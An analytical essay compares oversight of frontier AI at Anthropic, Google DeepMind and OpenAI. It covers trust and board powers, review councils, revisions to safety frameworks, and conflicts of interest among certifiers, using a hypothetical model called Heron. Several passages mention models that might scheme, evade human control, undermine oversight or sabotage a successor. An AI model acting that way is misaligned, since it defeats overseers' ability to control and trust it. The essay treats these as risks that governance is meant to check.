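The trust's direct powers come from the Responsible Scaling Policy. The strongest is the right to approve or reject a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk analysis.

Suppose Anthropic admits in Heron's report that the model would help people attack computer networks, but argues that three competitors already sell models that do much the same. Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, and it goes to the trust. If the trustees do nothing, Anthropic cannot proceed without breaking its own policy. This route is much quicker than replacing directors, because the trustees don't have to find new ones or persuade anyone.

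But the officer presumably judges which reports need the trust's approval, and the company could rewrite a report to rely on benefits instead. It might argue that Heron will help hospitals and software companies enough to justify its risks, and mention the competitors only in passing. The trust would then receive the report for information, after the company had made its decision.

The trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it approves the reviewers. If the trustees doubted the claim about the three competitors, they could ask specialists to test it. If the specialists found that the competitors' filters block most of the attacks Heron would assist, the case for training would be badly weakened, but the finding would not by itself stop the run. Amodei and the officer could accept the finding, dispute it, or argue that the benefits still outweighed the risks.

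An unfavorable review would still help the trust by giving the Class T directors a specific reason to intervene. Trustees who are not AI researchers may find it easier to defend a specialist's finding than their own impression of a long technical document.

The trust's direct powers work faster than electing directors but are easier to remove. Its right to elect directors is in Anthropic's charter, which courts can enforce. Its approval power is in a company policy, which the board can amend after only consulting the trust. Management might also cite the prospectus, which denies the trustees authority over strategy, if it ignored a refusal by the trust. The trust would then need the directors it elected to enforce the policy. It therefore needs a working majority on the board whichever power it uses.

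### Using the seats

The trust gained its board seats in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by the company's outside lawyers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explained that the trust would start with one of five directors, then move to two and later three as time passed or Anthropic reached certain milestones. Longterm Wiki dates the move to three to November 2024. The board later grew to seven seats, with four for the trust.

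The trust took much longer to fill the board seats. Jay Kreps, who runs the software company Confluent, was one of its early choices and served for about two years. Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, joined later. Anthropic's announcement did not specify who had elected Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House, but loops inferred by elimination that the trust had. Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined on 14 April 2026.

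Kreps stepped down the following month, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. The four directors had served together for less than seven weeks. The trust could apparently have elected a majority of the board from late 2024, but as far as the public record shows, it had one only briefly in the spring of 2026.

The trust exists for the rare occasion when the board splits between the trust's appointees and the other directors, and for nearly five months it left itself without the votes to win. There are innocent explanations for the delay. Anthropic sells to or competes with so many companies that experienced executives without a conflict must be scarce, and the trustees may have preferred a long search to a poor choice. The gap may not have changed any decision, since nothing suggests that the board split this way during those months.

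### Who the trustees are

Neil "Buddy" Shah, who made his career in global health, chairs the trust. Other appointees include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice; Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

Bernanke won a Nobel prize in 2022 for research on banks' role in financial crises. When he joined, he told Anthropic that AI's effects would depend partly on "the institutions we build around it". Daniela Amodei welcomed him mainly for his understanding of AI's economic effects, which have little to do with whether a particular model is safe to train.

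Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That is fair, but it may not be a serious weakness for the trust's main job of choosing directors, which takes judgement about people and some willingness to displease powerful ones. A central banker has at least worked in an institution meant to refuse things that politicians and markets want.

The direct powers are harder to exercise without technical knowledge. A trustee deciding whether to approve Heron's report would have to judge whether the staff's tests could have missed a dangerous ability and whether competitors' models are comparable. Outside reviewers can help with specific questions, but someone still has to know which questions to ask. A part-time trustee who depends on Anthropic's staff for explanations has the same problem as OpenAI's directors had in 2023. The trust would be stronger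 if it employed a safety researcher whom Anthropic could not fire.

No disagreement between the trust and Anthropic's management has become public, even over the February 2026 decision to drop the general promise to pause, on which the company would have consulted the trustees. The trustees may have agreed with the decision or won changes in private. Because the trust elects directors, it can also influence the company without open conflict, by choosing people who will ask difficult questions. As with OpenAI's advisory group, the lack of open conflict does not show how much influence the trust has.

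### The board's safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL, its members at the time of the filing were Narasimhan and Liddell, both from the trust's side of the board. Neither is an Anthropic employee or founder, which makes the committee more independent than OpenAI's original committee, which included Sam Altman.

Narasimhan's experience running a drug company is relevant because such companies have to show regulators that a product's benefits justify its risks before selling it, and their chief executives have to accept failed trials. Anthropic's Risk Reports make a similar argument about benefits, but the company itself judges whether that argument succeeds. Liddell knows how governments and large companies work. Neither man is an AI researcher, whereas OpenAI's committee includes two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano. The committee is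 also small, with only two members, so if one has to withdraw because of a conflict of interest, the other has to question management alone.

The bigger difference is that OpenAI's committee can halt a release, while Anthropic's policy gives the power to approve certain Risk Reports to the whole board and the trust. Anthropic's committee could still have influence if the other directors rely on it to read those reports closely, much as they rely on an audit committee to read the accounts. But to stop Heron, Narasimhan and Liddell would need to persuade at least two more directors on a full board.

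### Was the trust powerless?

The best-known criticism of the trust dates from the period when it could elect only one director. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that Anthropic had not published the trust's terms and that shareholders could apparently "overrule, modify, or abrogate" it. The company had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Anthropic had described a "failsafe" that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the arrangement, but it had not published the details.

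The essay also quotes the outside lawyers' statement that both the company and groups of shareholders who had held enough stock for long enough could enforce the trust agreement. This power might be useful if trustees neglected their duties, but it might equally allow large investors to sue trustees for giving the public benefit more weight than the investors wanted.

In the replies to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* on LessWrong, one commenter argued that Google and Amazon must have more power than the trust, because otherwise they would not have invested. The commenter reasoned that a pause of months or years would amount to leaving the AI race, and that no sensible investor would let a few trustees order one. Others answered that investors often accept a small chance of losing everything if the expected return is high enough. Google and Amazon might also have guessed,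 probably correctly, that nobody would ever order such a pause.

Later evidence supports the second view. In November 2026 Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies agreed to buy $26 billion of Class N stock, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range At $70-$78 Per Share; Launches Roadshow* (2026). Class N shares have no ordinary vote. The buyers also had Anthropic's warning, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, that its structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". Large companies will evidently invest heavily in Anthropic without votes to protect their money. Some of them also supply its chips and computing power, which gives them other ways to apply pressure.

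The prospectus answers part of the original criticism. The trust keeps its right to elect a majority of the board after the listing, and ordinary shareholders, including the largest funds, cannot elect or remove the directors it elects. The prospectus also warns investors about the trust, which is some evidence that the company does not expect it to yield whenever they complain.

Other doubts concern exceptions to the trust's right to elect and remove its directors. The word "generally" in the description of Class T implies that there are some. In the September charter, loops found signs that the trust was also party to a voting agreement, which might commit it to electing particular people. The agreement was not public then and may contain nothing unusual, but if it did bind the trustees' votes, they would have less freedom than their share suggests. Mowshowitz's claim about founders and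 employees raises the most serious version of this doubt. It places the threat inside the company, while the essay dealt mainly with the threat from outside investors.

It is also unclear whether legal rights like these work at all. Fortune (2026), discussing a Harvard Law paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, counts only three companies that have ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors in a for-profit business: Anthropic, OpenAI and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's both ran into serious trouble. Ben & Jerry's accuses its owner, Unilever, of dismissing its chief executive for supporting its political activism.

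Two cases are too few to establish much, and Anthropic's trust is in a better position than either. It elects most of the board that hires the chief executive, so no parent company can bypass the trust to replace him. Unlike OpenAI's directors in 2023, the trustees can replace an unwilling majority of the board without votes from the directors they are removing. They have not yet had to use that power against founders who hold half the general votes and lead the staff.

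## Google DeepMind's review councils

Several councils and forums review Google DeepMind's models, and their known members are all Google executives or staff, or directors of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Google DeepMind has neither a trust like Anthropic's nor a nonprofit parent like OpenAI's, although DeepMind's founders had wanted something more independent.

### The attempts at outside oversight

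When Google bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in January 2014, it reportedly promised the founders an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology. Google never published the board's membership, and no decision by the board is on the public record.

In March 2019 Google named eight outsiders to an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another declined to serve. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it.

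DeepMind's leaders also wanted legal independence, arguing that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had ended years of talks with them about a separate legal structure, similar to a nonprofit's. DeepMind remained a subsidiary, and in 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI research group.

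The 2019 council could only have advised Google. If DeepMind had become legally independent, its directors might have been able to withhold a model from Google, but OpenAI's crisis in 2023 suggests they would have struggled to do so while Google supplied the money and computers.

### Who advises and who approves

The Responsibility and Safety Council is the oldest of the current bodies. Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) describes it as a rotating group of senior leaders who had been meeting for more than five years. A separate team works with a model's developers to assess its risks and benefits. The council reads that assessment and the test results, then recommends whether to continue developing or deploying the model, and on what conditions. The council therefore has an advisory role in training as well as deployment.

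*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) lists the council's co-chairs in April 2025 as Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, senior director of responsibility. The council judges projects against Google's AI Principles, which management can also change. In 2023 the principles included a promise not to build weapons, which Google removed when it rewrote them in 2025.

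Dragan and colleagues describe a second body, the AGI Safety Council, led by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist. The council analyses the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, and recommends safety measures.

Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, describes two more bodies. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases" and is the only body that Google plainly describes as certifying them. The AGI Futures Council advises management and Alphabet's board on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI.

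| Body | Known members | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Senior leaders of Google DeepMind, in rotation | Recommends whether a model should proceed |
| AGI Safety Council | Led by Shane Legg | Recommends safety measures |
| Launch Review forum | Not given | Approves model releases |
| AGI Futures Council | Google's senior managers and Alphabet directors | Advises the board and management |

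Google's February 2026 account of these forums leaves out the two older councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council was still reviewing safety assessments in December 2025, according to Google DeepMind (2025). It is unclear whether the AGI Safety Council still meets, or how either council's advice reaches the people who approve a launch.

Alphabet's board could overrule any of these bodies, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the shareholders' votes.

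### From an early warning to a decision

Google DeepMind lists four versions of its framework. The latest, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), is from 17 April 2026 and has two kinds of threshold. At a critical capability level, a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A tracked capability level is lower and concerns harm that is significant but not severe.

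If Heron, the invented model from the first section, belonged to Google, it would go through these steps:

1. Before its first release outside the company, staff run "early warning evaluations". These measure how close Heron is to the thresholds in four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and AI research and misalignment.
2. If Heron crosses an alert threshold, which Google sets a little below each critical level, staff analyse the danger and write a response plan. If they find that Heron is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, the plan may simply adjust the alert threshold.
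3. Staff add safeguards, both to secure the weights and to limit what the model does in use.
4. They test the safeguards and assess the remaining risk. If Heron has reached a critical level, they also write a safety case.
5. Heron goes out "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable".
6. If later incidents or findings materially change the safety case, staff send it back to the same function.

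A model that reaches neither kind of threshold skips most of this review, because Google deems its risk acceptable for further development and deployment. The people who interpret the tests therefore largely determine whether the review happens. Later versions of Heron need a full assessment only if they are meaningfully more capable and Google believes the increase could undermine its earlier reasoning.

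The "appropriate governance function" could be the Launch Review forum, one of the councils, or a committee that Google has never mentioned publicly. The framework's governance section is one short paragraph that refers to legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures" but names no council, chair or officer. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk considers the update an improvement overall but calls the governance section "thin", and notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability.

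Google gives its reviewers broad discretion to decide what is acceptable. For misuse, they may consider how well the safeguards work, how many people will get the model, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and whether competitors already offer a similar model with weaker protection. Anthropic and OpenAI each attach conditions to the use of that last factor, but Google's framework has no special procedure for it.

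Google can make similar exceptions for security. It recommends a level of protection for model weights at each critical threshold, but a model can also pass if the company "otherwise" finds its security adequate or decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

### How the deciding body lost its name

Google first named bodies that approve its response plans in February 2025, then removed the names that September. Its wording on pausing has weakened since 2024, but its rules for internal use have become stricter. The earlier texts are Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) and *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which is version 3.0.

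| Version | Who decides | If safeguards are not ready | Approval before internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | No body named | Google "would put on hold" deployment or development, or take additional measures | None stated |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Governance bodies "such as" three named councils approve response plans | The plan "may involve" a hold | None stated |
| 3.0, September 2025 | "The appropriate governance function" | No mention of a hold | For large-scale use of models at a critical level for AI research |
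| 3.1, April 2026 | The same | No mention of a hold | For high-risk use of models at a critical or tracked level for AI research and misalignment |

Version 2.0 named three councils: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and a Google-wide Trust & Compliance Council. The words "such as" and "and/or" let management choose among them, but an outsider knew to ask Legg or Ibrahim about a decision. Google may have removed the names because large companies often reorganise their committees, which would make the policy out of date. It could solve this by keeping a current list on its website.

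Google also removed the numerical example from one of its thresholds for AI research. In version 1.0, a model met the threshold if it could significantly speed up work at a leading lab, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. In version 2.0, the example was a doubling of the overall rate of AI progress compared with 2020–2024. Since version 3.0, the threshold has been progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", with no figure. This gives reviewers more freedom to decide what "substantially" means and makes their decision harder for outsiders to check.

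Other changes made the framework stricter. According to Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 2.0 required an approved safety case only before "general availability", so a preview or trial might not have needed one. Version 3.0 extended the requirement to all external deployments of models at a critical level. Version 3.0 also introduced its conditions for accepting a risk with "for example". Google deleted that phrase in version 3.1, so the conditions now read more like requirements.

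### Internal use and training

For misuse risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, Google requires no approval before its own staff use a model. It reasons that background checks and access restrictions already deal with dishonest insiders.

The rules are stricter for models that might speed up AI research or evade human control. In September 2025, Google DeepMind began requiring a reviewed safety case for large internal deployments of advanced research models, which it said could pose risks (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 it changed the criterion from "large scale" to "high-risk", meaning uses that could enable severe threats, such as building internal security infrastructure or automating AI research. The governance function must find the remaining risk acceptable before any such use of a model at the relevant threshold.

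This is probably a better test, because three engineers using Heron to rewrite Google's security software could do more damage than 10,000 employees using it to summarise meetings. But staff can count users more easily than they can classify risks. Someone has to decide before the review that a use is high-risk, and Google does not specify who.

The framework no longer contains an explicit power to stop training, but one could infer such a power from a condition it retains. A model that reaches a threshold is acceptable for "further development" only if its security is adequate. If Heron reached a critical level halfway through training and its weights were poorly protected, Google would break its own framework by continuing. However, the governance function reviews models before deployment, and the framework has no step for referring a training run to it. The framework also explicitly does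 not require safeguards on a model's behavior in use for further development.

In 2023, Google DeepMind was exploring a system that would assign each frontier model to a risk category before training, based on its expected abilities. Staff would watch for unexpectedly strong results during training, and an expert committee would have to agree before anyone relaxed the safeguards. The published framework has no equivalent system. The Responsibility and Safety Council might still recommend halting development, as it could in 2023, but management could presumably reject the advice.

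### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental free to the public on 25 March 2025 without publishing any information about safety testing. Nine days later, Google's head of product for Gemini said the company had not published a model card (a short report on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests) because the release was "experimental". PauseAI, which campaigns against Google's conduct in this case, records this explanation in its timeline, *Open Letter Background Information*.

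Google had promised more than this at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where it agreed to disclose what its models could do and to be open about its risk assessments, Fortune (2025) reported. It could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit, but was supposed to share those details with its home government. A spokesperson told the magazine that the model had been tested before release. Fortune thought Google might also have broken a promise to explain the role of outsiders, because it did not answer when asked directly whether American or British government evaluators had received the model. Google published a brief model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release.

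Google may have tested the model thoroughly and been slow to write up the results, so the late report does not prove that the review was poor. But the "experimental" label mattered, because version 2.0 of the framework, then in force, required approval of a safety case only for general availability, and only if the model had reached a critical level. A company could release a model to the whole public, call it an experiment, and argue that this requirement did not yet apply. There is no public evidence that Google used this argument internally, and version 3.0 would have ruled it out.

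In the statements that Fortune and PauseAI reported, Google did not say who had approved the release. The framework listed the councils by name that spring, so the company could easily have said that one of them had reviewed the model.

### The restricted release of Gemini 4 Argon

Google handled its next contested launch much more cautiously. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the new flagship in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September, and at first only cyber defenders in the Fairwind Program got access. According to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, Google vets the organisations, limits access to approved teams and forbids them to share or resell it. Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for giving officials access to models before release.

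BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* quotes Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, writing that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach". The test results described in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* support him, since Google could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological information, and the tracked level for stealth, at which a model might undermine human oversight.

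The restriction had a commercial cost. The Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* noted that Google had not released a new flagship since November 2025, that its rivals had moved ahead, and that investors were worried about delays. The defenders and Google's own teams were to receive Argon without its usual cyber guardrails, so protection during this stage depended heavily on selecting the right users and monitoring what they did.

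The framework lets Google skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the governance function accepts the risk. It is unclear whether Google relied on this exception for Fairwind. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers all four areas of the framework, is dated October, after the first access began. Dragan and Popa (2026) presented the company's safety approach on 13 October in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

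Thousands of Google employees were already using Argon when it was announced, and its agents had analysed data from across the company's computers to free up memory. The governance function is supposed to approve high-risk internal uses of a model at the stealth threshold before they begin. Google found that it could not rule out Argon "approaching" this threshold, so it is unclear whether the company treated the threshold as reached and whether approval was necessary.

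The report also found that AI had not significantly accelerated Google's AI research from end to end, although it was automating some parts. Google can base such findings on better data about its own progress than anyone outside has, but this means that the company both supplies the evidence and judges it.

thezvi welcomed the report's 217 pages while complaining that many of its scores were hard to interpret. He quotes the model card as stating that red-team results, from people attacking the model to find its weaknesses, "satisfied required launch thresholds". Someone therefore set pass marks, and someone presumably confirmed that Argon had met them. By Google's own general description, the Launch Review forum should have approved the release. But the passages that thezvi quotes use "we", and the news reports attribute the decision to Google, so the forum's part in it remains an inference.

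### Are several layers safer than one officer?

A large company can make a reasonable case for layered review. At Google, a safety team, senior leaders from different departments, and a launch forum may each look at a model, whereas at Anthropic the chief executive and one officer usually decide, and they may share a blind spot. If three reviewers each miss a particular flaw one time in five, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only one time in 125. Google also employs experienced security and compliance staff, and its other businesses can pay for a delay.

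The calculation fails if the reviewers all rely on the same report. If a safety team overlooks a way of getting dangerous answers out of Heron, two other groups reading the team's summary will probably overlook it too. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) argue in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken a safety case that a developer writes about its own system. They examined Google DeepMind's published argument that its models were incapable of scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals of their own, and found new concerns that materially affected the argument's scope. This shows that a fresh reader can add something, though one outside review cannot show how good the internal ones usually are.

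Critics can also object that no one independent of management is known to sit on the forum that approves releases. OpenAI's board committee, by contrast, can halt a launch and has a chair from outside the company. Some of the Alphabet directors on Google DeepMind's AGI Futures Council may not work for the company, but that council only advises, and on long-term questions.

The public record does not show any Google council refusing a launch that management wanted, while OpenAI's committee has caused at least two delays, according to its chair's sworn testimony. Google's councils may have stopped or changed many models before anyone outside heard of them. The delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro, which investors noticed in 2026, could have been caused by a council or by an ordinary engineering problem.

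Multiple layers of review probably protect Google well against honest mistakes, particularly when reviewers run their own tests. They offer much less protection if senior management is determined to launch, because every known reviewer with a say over releases works for that management. thezvi makes a related argument about holistic judgements, which all three labs increasingly rely on. He says they work in a strong safety culture but fail where leaders only want the appearance of safety. He thinks the labs' practical decisions have been reasonable so far, but that "no one is willing to commit to anything".

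Google could give outsiders better evidence without revealing secrets. It could name the governance function and publish each year how many launches and internal uses that body approved, delayed or sent back for more work.

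## Conflicts of interest and the outside checks on them

Most people who certify or review models at the three labs work for the lab or own part of it, and nearly all rely on its managers for information. A decision-maker has a conflict of interest when the decision also affects something they want for other reasons, such as money or a promotion. A conflict does not prove that the decision was wrong, and there is no public evidence that money determined any particular scaling decision. But certifiers now depend more on judgement than on test scores, and someone with an interest in the result can favour one answer to a close question without being dishonest or even noticing.

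### What a 1% price move is worth

Anthropic's prospectus lists co-founder Dario Amodei as holding 245,259,100 Class A shares on 30 September 2026, according to Financial Express. In November Anthropic set a price range of $70 to $78 a share for its share sale, which values his holding at $17.2 billion to $19.1 billion. Within that range, a 1% change in the share price changes the value of his holding by $172 million to $191 million.

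These figures are rough because the range was the company's estimate before public trading, and the share count includes stock options, shares he has yet to receive, and shares he doesn't own but votes by proxy for others. The other six founders each hold 241 million to 244 million shares, none of them proxies, so the proxies probably add little to his total.

Suppose Anthropic has finished a hypothetical model, Heron, and delaying its release by three months would lower the share price by 3%. Amodei would lose more than $500 million on paper, while the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust would lose nothing because they own no shares.

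The Responsible Scaling Officer, who must also approve a model, may be no less conflicted than Amodei. Jared Kaplan, the last known holder of the post, had 242,351,170 shares, so a 1% change in the share price is worth $170 million to $189 million to him. Sam McCandlish, the first officer, had slightly more shares. Requiring two people to approve a model protects well against one person's mistake, but it does little about an interest they share.

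In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. If he keeps that pledge, his share of a 1% rise falls to between $34 million and $38 million, which may not matter much to someone who already has billions. I think this weakens the case that greed distorts his decisions. It does less to remove the conflict of interest, because a donor who believes in a cause also wants more to give. The same applies to the 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund that thezvi includes among Amodei's examples of costly steps, because a fund that holds Anthropic shares gains when their price rises.

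The founders have a strong reason to avoid a catastrophe that people could trace to Anthropic, because it would wipe out their shares. But Amodei can lose at most what he owns, while a disaster could do far more harm to other people. A launch with a small chance of enormous harm can therefore look better to a shareholder than to the public. Even so, Anthropic's leaders will sometimes give up revenue, as they did when they held back Claude Mythos.

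### Pay, promotion and the Boeing survey

Staff below the founders have less money at stake but are easier to dismiss. OpenAI's management chooses the members of the company's advisory group and decides each year whether to reappoint them. Like other employees, the people who write the test reports want raises and good projects.

Aviation offers the best-documented case of employees certifying their own company's product. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees do much of the checking that an aircraft meets its safety rules. Boeing pays them, but they act for the FAA when they do this checking. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a committee of the US House of Representatives investigated how the aircraft had won approval. Its report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), cites an internal Boeing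 survey from November 2016. Of the certifying employees who answered, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about what would happen if they reported it.

An AI lab's safety staff resemble Boeing's engineers in the most important respect, since both assess a product that their managers want to sell. Lab staff arguably have less support. A Boeing engineer who refused to sign could point to a written federal standard and a regulator outside the company, and many engineers still felt pressured. A lab employee who thinks Heron's safeguards are inadequate can point only to a policy that the company wrote and can rewrite.

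The comparison with Boeing fails in other respects. The FAA kept the final decision on whether the 737 MAX could fly and could take work back from Boeing, whereas nobody has delegated anything to the AI labs. The survey measured perceptions, so it does not show how often pressure changed a finding. Many people at AI labs joined because they worry about AI, which may make them more willing to object than the average engineer. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA the power to approve the people Boeing selects for this work and created penalties for managers who interfere with it. Safety staff at American AI labs have no equivalent protection when they assess a model.

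In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with an outside report on the Hugging Face breach. The stated reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside collaboration on safety. He leaves open whether the firings were justified but expects them to discourage other staff from talking to outsiders. That seems likely even if OpenAI had good cause, since colleagues will not know exactly what the researchers were not allowed to share.

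### Outside business interests

Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI, but he did own shares in companies that dealt with it. One was Reddit, which agreed in May 2024 to let OpenAI use its users' posts. OpenAI handled this conflict roughly as a company should. When it announced the deal, it disclosed his stake and said that its chief operating officer had led the negotiations and its independent directors had approved the deal.

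Members of the Safety and Security Committee have outside interests too. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service sells access to chatbots from OpenAI and its competitors. A delayed OpenAI model could hurt or help that business, depending on what Poe's customers use. Zico Kolter co-founded Gray Swan, which looks for weaknesses in AI models and sells protection against them. Its natural customers include AI labs. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team became METR, one of the organisations now assessing OpenAI. If METR and OpenAI disagreed about access, the dispute could reach a committee that includes Christiano.

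None of these ties looks disqualifying. People who understand AI security usually have other work in the field, so a rule against all such ties would leave the committee with members who could not understand a test report. Christiano's connection may even make him more sympathetic to an outside assessor than other directors.

Whether a director with a conflict withdraws from the decision matters more. OpenAI announced in March 2024 that it had strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, but it did not explain in the announcement when a director must withdraw. The Reddit deal was an easy case because Altman's interest was obvious and concerned a single contract. D'Angelo's interest could bear on almost every major release, and he cannot usefully sit on the committee if he withdraws each time.

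### When the company picks the auditor

Outside review does not remove a conflict of interest if the reviewer depends on the company. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported bad news risked losing the client.

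The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years and took 473 plants, of which they randomly assigned about half to a new system. Under that system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not choose.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Engineers revisited some plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
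- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate pollution, while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. Although the pollution limits hadn't changed, the plants also polluted less, by about 0.2 standard deviations, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters.

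This is unusually good evidence because the trial assigned plants to the new system at random, so the system, rather than differences between the plants, explains the change. But the trial introduced the new rules together, so it cannot fully separate the effect of randomly assigning auditors from the effects of central payment and repeat measurements.

The Gujarat example applies only partly to AI labs. An engineer can check a chimney reading by measuring again, but two capable evaluators could honestly disagree about whether Heron would sabotage its successor. Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant that broke the limits, which gave plants a reason to respond to an honest report. Several AI evaluators also take no fee. METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although labs give it model access and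 free usage, which it also uses for its own research and engineering.

An evaluator that takes no money from a lab still depends on it for access to the next model. A lab that disliked METR's report on Heron could choose another evaluator next time, much as a plant in Gujarat could choose another auditor before the trial. The most helpful parts of the trial would therefore be those that take this choice away from the lab. A group of labs could pay into one fund, and an outside body could assign the assessors and have a second team repeat some of their tests.

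### Reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's policy has fairly strict rules about who can review its Risk Reports. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and everyone above them in the organisation can have no financial interest in Anthropic. Those individuals also cannot be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Anthropic also says reviewers should not be teams whose income and success depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. Anthropic still selects the reviewer, but the trust must approve the choice. These rules address much of the problem that the Gujarat trial exposed.

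For now, the outside review can expose a weak decision but comes too late to stop it. Anthropic shares a report with the outside reviewer within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, by which time Amodei and the officer have already approved it. The reviewer then has 30 days to comment publicly. Anthropic hopes eventually to complete the review before the board and the trust consider the report, which would give them an independent opinion when their approval is required.

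Anthropic must obtain a review whenever the trust asks for one. Otherwise, it needs one only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The chief executive, the officer, the board or the trust can each decide that the omissions are that serious. This rule is sensible because none of them can block the others. But Anthropic decides whether a model counts as highly capable. If it applies that threshold too leniently, it can avoid a review that might catch the mistake, unless the trust requests one.

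METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports anyway, and in May 2026 it found that the section on automated research in the February report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR judged the sample too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get reliable answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. To its credit, Anthropic had given METR non-public evidence and a draft of an internal review, and had answered more than two dozen questions, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records.

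The August report fared better. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months after the date the report covered. The trust could have requested a formal review of the August report but had not done so when thezvi examined the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He thought the trust should at least request one next time.

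On the same day, METR published a broader study of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. METR compared Anthropic's progress with its actual pace in that earlier period, not with a hypothetical company that had no AI tools. The estimate therefore bears directly on the threshold, which a doubling in the pace of progress can meet. Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her own reading of the report, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

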